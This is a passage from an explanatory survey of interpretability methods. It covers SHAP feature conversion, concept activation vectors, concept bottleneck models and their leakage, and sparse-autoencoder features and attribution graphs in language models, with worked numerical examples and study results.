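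The four yes-or-no columns become a single line for the wilderness area, which sums their contributions. The two distances to water combine into one, √(450² + 56²) ≈ 453 metres. The three light measurements become an overall light level.

| Feature as the reader sees it | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Subalpine (3,179 m) | +0.20 |
| Distance to water | 453 m | −0.03 |
| Light level | High | +0.02 |
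| Wilderness area | Comanche Peak | +0.16 |
| **Total** | | **+0.35** |

The reader now has four lines instead of ten, and the total is the same. But the light level appears to be the least important feature because it combines the two largest contributions in the original list, −0.30 and +0.28, which nearly cancel. The shorter explanation therefore hides the model's strong response to the difference between morning and afternoon light, a difference that probably depends on the direction the slope faces. Showing morning and afternoon light separately would add only one line.

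The zone name also loses some information. Another patch in the paper is subalpine but lies at 3,123 metres, and with the same weight its elevation would contribute +0.15. A reader who saw only "subalpine" could not explain the difference, so the number should stay beside the name.

Missing values need a label too. If nobody had measured the elevation, software might have filled in the average. Elevation's contribution would then be zero, and a reader could conclude that elevation didn't matter when its value was unknown. The satellite operators asked for such labels after they were confused by displays that mixed real and estimated values.

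### Adding up SHAP contributions

Adding contributions always preserves the total but can divide it unfairly between features. Suppose a house-price model adds 0.60 to its score only if a house is large and near the bay. Its inputs are "large", "near bay" and "inland", and the baseline is a small inland house. The score rises only when all three inputs have changed.

If SHAP treats the three inputs separately, each gets a third of the credit, or 0.20, so location gets 0.40 in total and size gets 0.20. If SHAP changes the two location inputs together, location and size get 0.30 each. The second split is easier to defend, because whether a house is near the bay or inland is a single fact. Changing the inputs separately also creates impossible houses that are both near the bay and inland.

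*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) notes that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls the common practice of adding up the members' values "generally not justified". *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

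The two answers agree in a linear model, as long as the method changes each input independently of the others, because a linear model has no interactions to divide. Adding up the age contributions was therefore reasonable for the child-abuse model. It is less safe for the tree-based models and neural networks that people often explain with SHAP.

### What readers thought of converted features

Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) built Pyreal, software that automates these conversions, and tested whether people preferred the results. They recruited 94 people online and showed them SHAP explanations of house prices and students' exam results. Each person saw converted features for one topic and the model's own features for the other, and rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5.

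| Participants | Converted features | Model's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience with data | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More experience with data | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Worked in real estate (house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The conversion helped the people it was meant for, while those who knew more about data rated the model's own features higher. But when 20 new participants saw both versions side by side, even those with more experience preferred the converted one in 61 of 80 comparisons, and those with less experience preferred it in 110 of 120.

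These are opinions about usefulness, and the study didn't test whether anyone could predict the model's output. The participants' comments are more informative. One participant asked what −0.58 bedrooms meant. People with little data experience questioned the model's reasoning in seven comments on the converted explanations, but in only one on the unconverted explanations. For example, they objected that income had too much influence on price in the converted version. People apparently need to understand the features before they can disagree with the model.

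People can misread even clear features. Each row in a housing dataset described a block of houses, but some people from the real estate industry assumed it described a single home, and one of them couldn't understand why it had 190 bedrooms.

### When a friendlier feature hides a fault

A developer can hide information in any conversion, by accident or on purpose. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether a person will commit another crime and gives Black people higher risk scores. A developer could combine race with other features under the heading "socioeconomic factors". If race contributed +0.20, income −0.12 and housing −0.08, the combined line would show zero, and the defendant could not tell that race had affected the score.

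A developer can change how important a feature appears without using a composite. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) show in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that ordinary choices, such as dividing age into ranges or encoding race in a particular way, can have this effect. They warn that someone could use this to conceal discrimination.

Developers can do similar damage unintentionally when they tidy up an explanation. If a developer removed missing birth dates from the display because screeners found them confusing, the explanation would be more pleasant to read, but the model would still use them and screeners would lose their only chance to object. If a feature makes no sense to specialists, the developer should first find out why the model relies on it and consider retraining the model without it.

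Removing every unfamiliar feature from the model is also risky, because some may reflect real patterns that specialists haven't noticed. The senior physician who used VBridge was surprised that carboxyhaemoglobin, a sign of carbon monoxide in the blood, had raised a patient's predicted risk. She wanted to study it further with her team, which is better than deleting the feature or trusting it.

### From the reader to the test

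None of these projects sets out a complete design procedure, but together they suggest an order of work:

1. Find out who will read the explanation, what they will decide and how long they have. Watch them work before showing them a model, as the researchers did with the screeners.
2. Note the evidence they discuss and the words they use for it. The screeners spoke of "factors", so Sibyl avoids the word "feature".
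3. Put familiar features into the model itself where accuracy allows. If the forest model used the overall light level as an input, the explanation wouldn't have to hide any difference between morning and afternoon.
4. For the other features, keep a record of every conversion and how to reverse it. Mark estimated values, and keep a link to the original data.
5. Group related features and choose how many to show first. Let readers open each group, and warn them when it contains large contributions with opposite signs.
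6. Compare the converted explanation with the model's own features. The totals should match, and an auditor should be able to see both versions.
7. Test it with the intended readers. Ask them to predict how the model's output would change if one fact changed, and include a case in which the model is wrong to see whether they notice.

These projects mostly left out the last step. They collected ratings and comments, which helped improve the wording, but the experiments with flats in New York showed that people can follow a model's arithmetic and still accept its mistakes.

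### Features and explanations written by language models

Language models can propose features, calculate their values from text and describe the results in sentences. This could save specialists a lot of work, but researchers have mostly judged the features by how well they predict.

In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), language models created features from text that accompanied ordinary table columns. One feature, which rated the spelling and capitalisation of a title, had an average SHAP contribution of 1.10, compared with 0.67 for the strongest ordinary column in the same data. The paper concludes that such features can turn individual decisions into "transparent audit trails".

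That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A large SHAP contribution shows that the model uses a feature, but not that a person understands it. Another important feature in the same data was "tone_formality_vs_fragmentation", which many readers would struggle to interpret. The paper defines the top features, but a reader may still be unable to recalculate values assigned by a language model.

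*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tests feature discovery more directly. Language models compare items two at a time and generate reasons for each comparison, and a statistical model combines those reasons into features. In a controlled experiment and on real data, this method recovered features significantly better than prompting a language model for them, even when that model was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. It also produced fewer, less repetitive features.

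A language model may do well on public data sets partly because it has read about which features work well on them. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) therefore adds a company's private data to its 13 public data sets. Lim and Yoon (2025) found in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering* that reliability varied significantly between data sets, though good features improved predictions from a few examples by up to 10.52%.

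Names that help people don't necessarily help a language model make predictions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) re-examines an experiment on credit data in which the model scored 0.09 higher with the original column names than with altered ones, but 0.13 lower than with only the values. The values-only version also removed the surrounding sentence structure, so the paper proposes a fairer comparison that keeps the structure and uses neutral names such as "feature_001".

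Other researchers use language models to turn a list of contributions into a short narrative. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 for this and reports that the narratives improved people's comprehension and experience in four surveys. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to write the narrative and another to grade it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives scored well, especially when the writing model had a few good examples to follow, but grading remained difficult in complex subjects.

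A narrative may also include reasons that aren't in the list of contributions. If the list shows only that missing birth dates lowered a child's risk score, a language model might add that the parents probably had little contact with the child. A screener would then be less likely to question the feature. To prevent this, the grader has to count any added reason as an error, even if it sounds plausible.

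## Explaining predictions with named concepts

Some reasons for a prediction are not parts of the input. People recognise a zebra because it is striped, but "striped", like the sepia tone of a photograph, is not a region that LIME could paint over. Concept-based explanations refer to such properties directly. A concept is a property with a human name, such as "striped" or "has a bed", and people usually define it by labelling examples. Researchers either look for the concept inside an existing network or train a new network that has to use it.

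### Finding a concept inside a trained network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of the first kind, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). At each layer, an image classifier turns a photo into a list of numbers called activations. To represent the concept "striped", the analyst chooses a layer, collects photos of striped things and random photos, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations at that layer. The linear classifier's weights, scaled to a length of 1, are the concept activation vector v, which points in the direction in which activations become more typical of striped things.

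The next step measures how the network's zebra score h would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for photo x, and the gradient ∇h(a) gives the rate at which the zebra score rises with each activation. Suppose the layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For a photo with a gradient of (2, −1), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations toward "striped" would raise the zebra score. For a photo with a gradient of (1, −2), S is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the same change would lower it.

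The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photos, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of S, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction.

TCAV also avoids the problem of meaningless coordinates, because a direction can have a meaning even when no single coordinate does. If someone rotated the activations and adjusted the rest of the network to match, the gradient and the concept vector would rotate together, so S would stay the same.

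Any collection of photos, even a random one, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. This test rejected "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained networks on photos with captions, such as a taxi with the word "cab" below it. In some training sets, many of the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on photos without captions showed whether it relied on the picture or the words, and the TCAV scores matched this closely. The researchers also asked 50 online workers to judge the same thing from saliency maps. The workers were right only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. But they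 never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand TCAV scores any better than saliency maps.

In a medical test of TCAV, the network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Doctors associate one kind of aneurysm with grade 2, but TCAV gave it a fairly high score for grade 1, and the network did often grade mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance, but TCAV can reveal the problem without giving her a way to correct it.

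### A model that has to use the concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a design that does allow corrections. One part of the model, g, predicts the concepts from the input x. Another part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts and nothing else:

concepts = g(x)

answer = f(concepts)

Suppose that a model uses three concepts to tell two American sparrows apart. With weights invented here, a positive score means a Savannah sparrow and a negative score means a Le Conte's sparrow:

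score = −0.5 + 2.0 × (striped chest) + 1.0 × (white throat) − 1.5 × (warm-coloured chest)

A photo shows a Savannah sparrow in evening light. The model detects a white throat and a warm-coloured chest but misses the stripes, so the score is −0.5 + 0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = −1.0, and it predicts Le Conte's. A user who can recognise a striped chest can change that concept from 0 to 1 without knowing either species. The score becomes −0.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = +1.0, and the prediction changes to Savannah.

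Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In the first, f learns from the true concepts. In the second, it learns from the concepts that g predicts. In the third, both parts learn together by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

A small λ lets the model change what its concepts measure if this improves the answer.

On photos of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, the jointly trained bottleneck named the wrong species 19.9% of the time and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays with ten concepts, all three bottlenecks were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale of 0 to 3.

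A program, not a radiologist, made these corrections by looking up the recorded value of each concept, so the result assumes a user who always agrees with the records. In one version of the X-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error, because its "bone spur" concept no longer quite matched what radiologists mean by the term.

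### People with 8, 16 and 32 concepts

People can't realistically check 112 concepts for every photo of a bird, and some methods use more than 1,000. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

Each worker in the concept groups saw a photo of a scene and ticked the concepts in it, such as "wall" or "sky". The page used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four types of scene, and updated the scores as the worker went along. The worker then chose the type they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photos of each type instead of concepts.

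| Explanation | People | Median time per photo | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People spent more time in total on longer lists but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32. Haste may be one reason people missed more. Another may be that the longer lists contained more obscure items. The list of 32 included "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are harder to spot than a wall. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having more concepts from that of having harder ones.

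The accuracy figures for concepts are based on the concepts workers ticked, not the scenes they chose. The researchers took the scene type that scored highest from each person's ticks and checked whether it matched the model's prediction. They used only photos for which perfect ticks would give that prediction, so every error comes from concepts that people missed or ticked wrongly. The figures don't show whether people could work out the prediction from the weights.

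Accuracy hardly changed from 8 to 32 concepts, probably because many of the extra concepts had small weights. In the paper's example of a bedroom, "bed" has a weight of 4.2 and "flower" only 0.1, so missing a flower rarely matters. The advantage of concepts over example photos was at most five percentage points, which chance could easily produce with groups of 25, and looking at examples was faster.

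### Is 32 an upper bound?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations with more than 32 concepts are much less useful in practice. The recognition task can't support this limit, because they tested no more than 32 concepts and so can't show that 40 or 64 would be much worse. Nor did recognition drop suddenly at 32. It was already lower with 16 concepts than with 8, although that difference alone could be due to chance. Participants given 32 concepts saw only five photos each instead of ten, because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

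The figure depends more on what people said they preferred. The workers saw charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's predictions, then chose the size they wanted. Of those who answered, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. These choices reflect both a dislike of long lists and a judgment about how much accuracy matters, and someone who audits models for a living might choose differently. A designer who wants a number from this study could justify 16 as well as 32, since nearly three-quarters of the workers chose 16 or fewer.

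People had to look for each extra concept in the photo, but the concepts stayed on the screen, so the limit also has little to do with working memory.

### Different labels, different reasons

Short explanations can still be wrong about the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, using concepts from two collections of labelled photos, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

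The two collections contain very different photos. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photos but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" was among the main concepts for a cornfield only with Pascal. TCAV also depended on the collection. The researchers trained a concept vector for each of 32 concepts on both collections and measured how closely the two vectors agreed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was below 0.1, even though both vectors usually identified the concept well in their own collection. The researchers recommend using labelled photos that resemble the model's training data, but few such collections exist.

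The second problem is that many concepts are harder to learn than the answers they are supposed to explain. The researchers scored how well a classifier could pick out photos with a given property, with 100 as a perfect score. "Bathroom" scored 43, "toilet" 40, "shower" 19 and "bathtub" 11. A network that finds bathrooms more easily than bathtubs probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding a bathtub. Including "bathtub" in the explanation may only reflect that the two tend to occur together.

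This comparison favours the scenes, because the whole network had learned to recognise them, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier using features learned for another task. Better training might make bathtubs easier to find. Even so, the gap was very large for birds, with a median score of 2.3 for the concepts and 65.9 for the species.

That seems to contradict Koh and colleagues, whose bottlenecks got about 97% of the same 112 concepts right. But Koh's team had given every bird of a species the same labels. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings, even in photos where the wings were hidden. A model that recognised the species could therefore get every concept right without detecting any of them.

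### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept leaks when its value carries information about the answer beyond what its name describes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

Continuous concept values let a model pass along information that a reader can't see. Suppose the sparrow model has to recognise a third species that also has a striped chest, a white throat and a warm-coloured chest. If the concepts are yes-or-no, the model can't distinguish this species from a Savannah sparrow with the same three features. But continuous values let the first part of the model give "striped chest" a value of 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other, and the second part can learn to use that difference. A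 reader would see a striped chest in both cases and not know why the predictions differ.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this with artificial data in which the concepts contain no information about the answer. A bottleneck with continuous values was still highly accurate, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when the values were binary.

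Binary values are also easier to read, but they can make an explanation less faithful. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, explained scene classifiers with 16 concepts in three forms: yes or no, a probability, or any number. They then measured the distance between the explanation's output and the classifier's:

| Classifier | Yes or no | Probability | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 4.20 | 6.79 | 0.93 |
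| 16 types of scene | 2.95 | 2.54 | 1.26 |

The researchers describe a trade-off between fidelity and ease of understanding. Unrestricted numbers matched the classifier most closely, but probabilities did worse than yes-or-no values in the first row. The comparison also changed the source of the values as well as their type, because the yes-or-no values came from human labels and the others came from the classifier's own activations. Part of the better match may be due to leakage.

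Rounding the values doesn't remove all leakage. There are far more combinations of 112 yes-or-no concepts than there are bird species, so the list as a whole can identify the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier could recover the species 69.0% of the time from a bottleneck's continuous concept scores and 68.5% from the rounded scores. That bottleneck had learned from labels smoothed by species. When it learned from separate labels for each photo, rounding lowered the figure more, from 57.2% to 52.1%.

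The audit also estimated how accurate a bird model could be if it used only the information in the named concepts. Classifiers given only the human labels for each photo identified at most 37.5% of the birds correctly, while common bottlenecks exceed 70%. The true limit may be higher, because a single online worker labelled each photo and yes-or-no labels leave out differences of degree. But much of the bottlenecks' extra information came from elsewhere in the photo. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to small patches of the photo, the accuracy achievable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head, which is a good clue to its species.

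They also examined concept embedding models, a popular variant that keeps a list of numbers behind each visible concept score. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though a user watching only the concept scores would see almost no change.

Leakage also undermines corrections. If "curved beak" tracks the look of the whole bird, a user who corrects it after examining the beak supplies a value that the model uses as evidence about the whole bird. The audit didn't test corrections directly, and according to the audit, some leakage may be harmless when the list of concepts is incomplete. In that case, a designer could add a final line for "other visual evidence", which would at least show readers that the named concepts don't fully explain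 the prediction.

### Concepts proposed by language models

Labelling thousands of photos by hand is expensive, so many recent bottlenecks get their concepts from a language model. An early example, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), used GPT-3 to produce 4,523 concepts for ImageNet. A second run of the same procedure produced 4,380 concepts and almost the same accuracy, 71.89% compared with 71.95%. But the concepts behind individual decisions, and their weights, could be quite different, so the explanation a user gets may depend on which list GPT-3 produced.

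Large sets also make it hard to tell whether the names matter. *VLG-CBM* (2024) cites evidence that, as the number of concepts grows, a random set can approach the accuracy of a carefully chosen one. It therefore compares models by their number of effective concepts:

number of effective concepts = non-zero weights ÷ number of possible answers

A model with 200 species and 6,000 non-zero weights has 30 effective concepts, which is the average number per species. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), whose concepts also come from language models, keeps this number near 30 in its main comparison and judges the models mainly by accuracy. Although 30 is below the supposed limit of 32, someone who asks why the model chose one species over another may need the concepts for both, which could be as many as 60.

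A language model can also propose concepts that don't help with the task or that a network can't learn from the available data. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) raises this objection and builds its bottleneck from concepts the original network has already learned. It also controls how many concepts contribute to each prediction.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also starts with features found inside a network without human labels. Its method builds a small model by adding one feature at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining difference between the small model and an accurate black-box model. It stops at a few dozen features. For each new input, the small model goes through these features in order and can stop as soon as it is confident enough, so an easy photo may need only a few. The short list contains every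 feature used in the prediction, whereas a list of the top ten of 10,000 weights leaves out the rest.

AnyBottle names the features last. Automated agents can test a possible name by editing images, for example to find out whether a feature responds to colour or to shape. Stammer and colleagues still advise a person to check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen but not for thousands. Their evaluation covers accuracy, the number of concepts and the consistency of each concept, but none of its research questions is about how well people understand the result.

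Corrections are less dependable with automatically produced concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested corrections on artificial data about robots, where the researchers knew the right concepts. Correcting uncertain concepts made most models more accurate when the concept set contained the right concepts or ones discovered from the data, but could make models less accurate when the set was produced automatically.

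### Tests with users in 2026

Two recent projects did involve people. In *Clarity* (2026), participants used only a model's concepts to judge whether its prediction was correct. Concepts that supported the prediction appeared in green, and those that opposed it appeared in red. To avoid overwhelming people, the researchers showed at most 70 concepts, more than twice the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed. For one scene in the paper, one method selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, 11 of them correct, so a reader of the longer list would have to check 34 more concepts for only one more correct one.

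Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concepts improve people's decisions. They used only six concepts per task to limit mental load, and took them from existing labelled data instead of a language model. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. Participants worked without the model, saw its answer, saw its answer and concepts, or saw both and could change the concepts. The model was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

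People were right about the emails 76% of the time on their own, 81% with the model's answer, and 83% with the concepts, whether or not they could change the concepts. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of help. But when the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The concepts apparently gave some people a reason to doubt the model's answer, which the visible weights had not done in the experiments with flats.

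Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that adding concepts to the model's answer helps only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people interact with the model. The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were partly a matter of opinion. A user who isn't sure whether an email has an operational tone can't confidently correct a model that labels it that way.

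## Features discovered inside neural networks

A concept bottleneck starts with a list of named concepts. Many researchers who study language models do the reverse. They break a network's internal activity into parts without deciding in advance what the parts should be, and then try to name them. This can reveal reasons that nobody thought to look for, but it can also produce millions of parts that someone has to interpret.

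### More concepts than neurons

A network's neurons, the individual units whose activity a computer can record, are hard to interpret because most of them are polysemantic, which means that they respond to apparently unrelated inputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes one proposed reason, called superposition. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

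Suppose that a network has only two neurons and has to represent three subjects. It can give each subject a direction:

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Law | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.50 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three subjects, so no single label fits it. The arrangement still works as long as each text has one subject. If a text covers football and law, the activity adds up to (0.50, 0.87), the opposite of the activity for cooking. If it covers all three, the activity adds up to (0, 0), the same as for a text about none of them. Superposition is therefore practical only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since most texts don't involve most subjects.

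### A sparse autoencoder worked by hand

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. SPINE did something similar with word embeddings, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to activity inside language models. The first half of the network, the encoder, converts the recorded activity x into a list of feature strengths c. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

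c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of weights with one row for each feature, the two b terms are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far x̂ is from x. The second is an L1 penalty on the strengths.

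In the two-neuron example, the encoder and decoder can both use the three directions in the table, with the constants set to zero. For a text about football, x is (1, 0). The encoder multiplies x by each direction and gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into strengths of 1, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns exactly (1, 0).

Strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would also give exactly (1, 0), because the extra contributions cancel. Both descriptions have the same reconstruction loss, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first, which has a single active feature.

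For a text about football and law, the encoder gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It finds the right subjects but gives them only half the correct strength, which leaves a reconstruction loss of 0.25. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 would have given an exact reconstruction, but this encoder has only one step to find them.

A dictionary can contain many more features than a given text activates. Here the dictionary has three features, and a text about football activates one. In a network with enough neurons, a dictionary could have a thousand features, and the same text might still activate only one or two.

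Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report both quantities in *Circuit Tracing* for two language models made by their company, Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in a network, while a transcoder predicts the output of part of the network from its input. Transcoders therefore make it easier to link features into the steps of a calculation.

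| Language model | Features in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Share active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model with 18 layers | 10 million | 88 | 0.0009% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 0.0008% | 21.7% |

When the researchers made the dictionary for Haiku larger, the average number of features active on each token (a word or a piece of one) fell, partly because they also increased the penalty. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily make the explanation of one prediction longer, but it does leave more features to label.

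### Labels for 30 million features

To label a feature, researchers usually read passages of text in which it is active and look for what the passages have in common. At one minute per feature, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to label 30 million features. Researchers therefore often ask a language model to read the passages and write the label.

A language model can also score labels. One way is to give it a label and some new passages and ask which passages activate the feature. Ameisen and colleagues used two automatic measures of how interpretable their features were, and both improved as the dictionaries grew. But for the features in their explanations, they used automatic labels only as an occasional starting point, because they found human labels more reliable.

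People can also mislabel features, even in simple arithmetic. One feature in Haiku was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, as in 36 + 59. The researchers had thought from text examples alone that it meant "the sum ends in 5". That label was too broad, because 7 + 8 and 2 + 3 also end in 5.

There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99. In 1,000 of them the sum ends in 5, and in 200 of those, one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the feature responds to these two digits in either order, the wrong label, "the sum ends in 5", is true in all 200 cases where the feature is active. A test that used only those cases would give the label a perfect score. To reveal the mistake, the test would have to include some of the other 800 sums that end in 5.

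The researchers found this error because they could check the feature on every possible addition. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so a label such as "harmful request" could be wrong in the same way without anyone noticing. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse their mistakes must be when they interpret dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request.

Weak activity is especially hard to label, because features whose strongest examples share a clear theme often respond weakly to unrelated things. Some features also respond strongly to unrelated things. One that helped explain an answer about the basketball player Michael Jordan was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

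### Reducing a circuit diagram to a readable size

The Anthropic researchers draw attribution graphs to show how active features produce an answer, which a list of those features doesn't show. Each graph is a diagram of one prediction. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, possible outputs and error terms, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, use features found inside the model to explain how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their simplified diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

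The researchers then tested the diagram on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the features affect the output as the diagram predicts.

The full graph is far larger than this. With 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and more than 2.7 million possible pairs. A pruning program calculates how much each node influences the output through all paths and removes the least influential nodes. With the usual settings, it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which leaves about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 of the arrows.

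Ameisen and colleagues use one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, to show the effect of different settings. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (usual setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

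Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related nodes by hand into "supernodes". For example, in an acronym prompt about "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers treat them as one unit because only the initial D matters for the acronym.

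A supernode is a kind of cognitive chunk, and as with other chunks, the right grouping depends on the purpose. In a prompt about technology, the differences between the three "digital" features might matter. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groups they needed. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, test features on prompts that vary one concept at a time and group the features that respond alike.

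The final drawings also omit features that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as one that marks a prompt as a maths problem. The researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these drawings account for. The completeness scores therefore apply to the pruned graph, while most readers see only the simpler drawings.

### What the error terms hide

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the original model exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted the largest one for the corresponding parts of the small model, it predicted the same next token for only half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the small model got wrong or found very easy.)

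To explain a single prompt, researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original model's. The outputs then match exactly, even if the features missed something. An error term can influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what caused it or what it represents.

Sometimes the error terms contain the part of the computation that researchers want to understand. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

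Other gaps don't appear as errors. Language models use attention to move information from one token to another, and the graph takes the pattern of attention as given. When Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, it chose the right option, B. The graph showed that the information came from the letter B, but not how the model had connected B with the correct year. A reader who checked only the completeness score could wrongly think that the graph explained the answer.

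The original model may also work differently from its replacement. When the researchers changed some activity in both models, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The diagram is therefore a hypothesis, and each important step in it needs its own test.

### Two hours for a short prompt

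Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trained reader can spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. Anthropic gives a similar estimate of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

If failures take as long as successes, each satisfying explanation requires four to eight hours. This estimate rests on the researchers' impressions of their own work, with an interface they designed and know well. They did not test whether someone else would reach the same explanation from the same graph.

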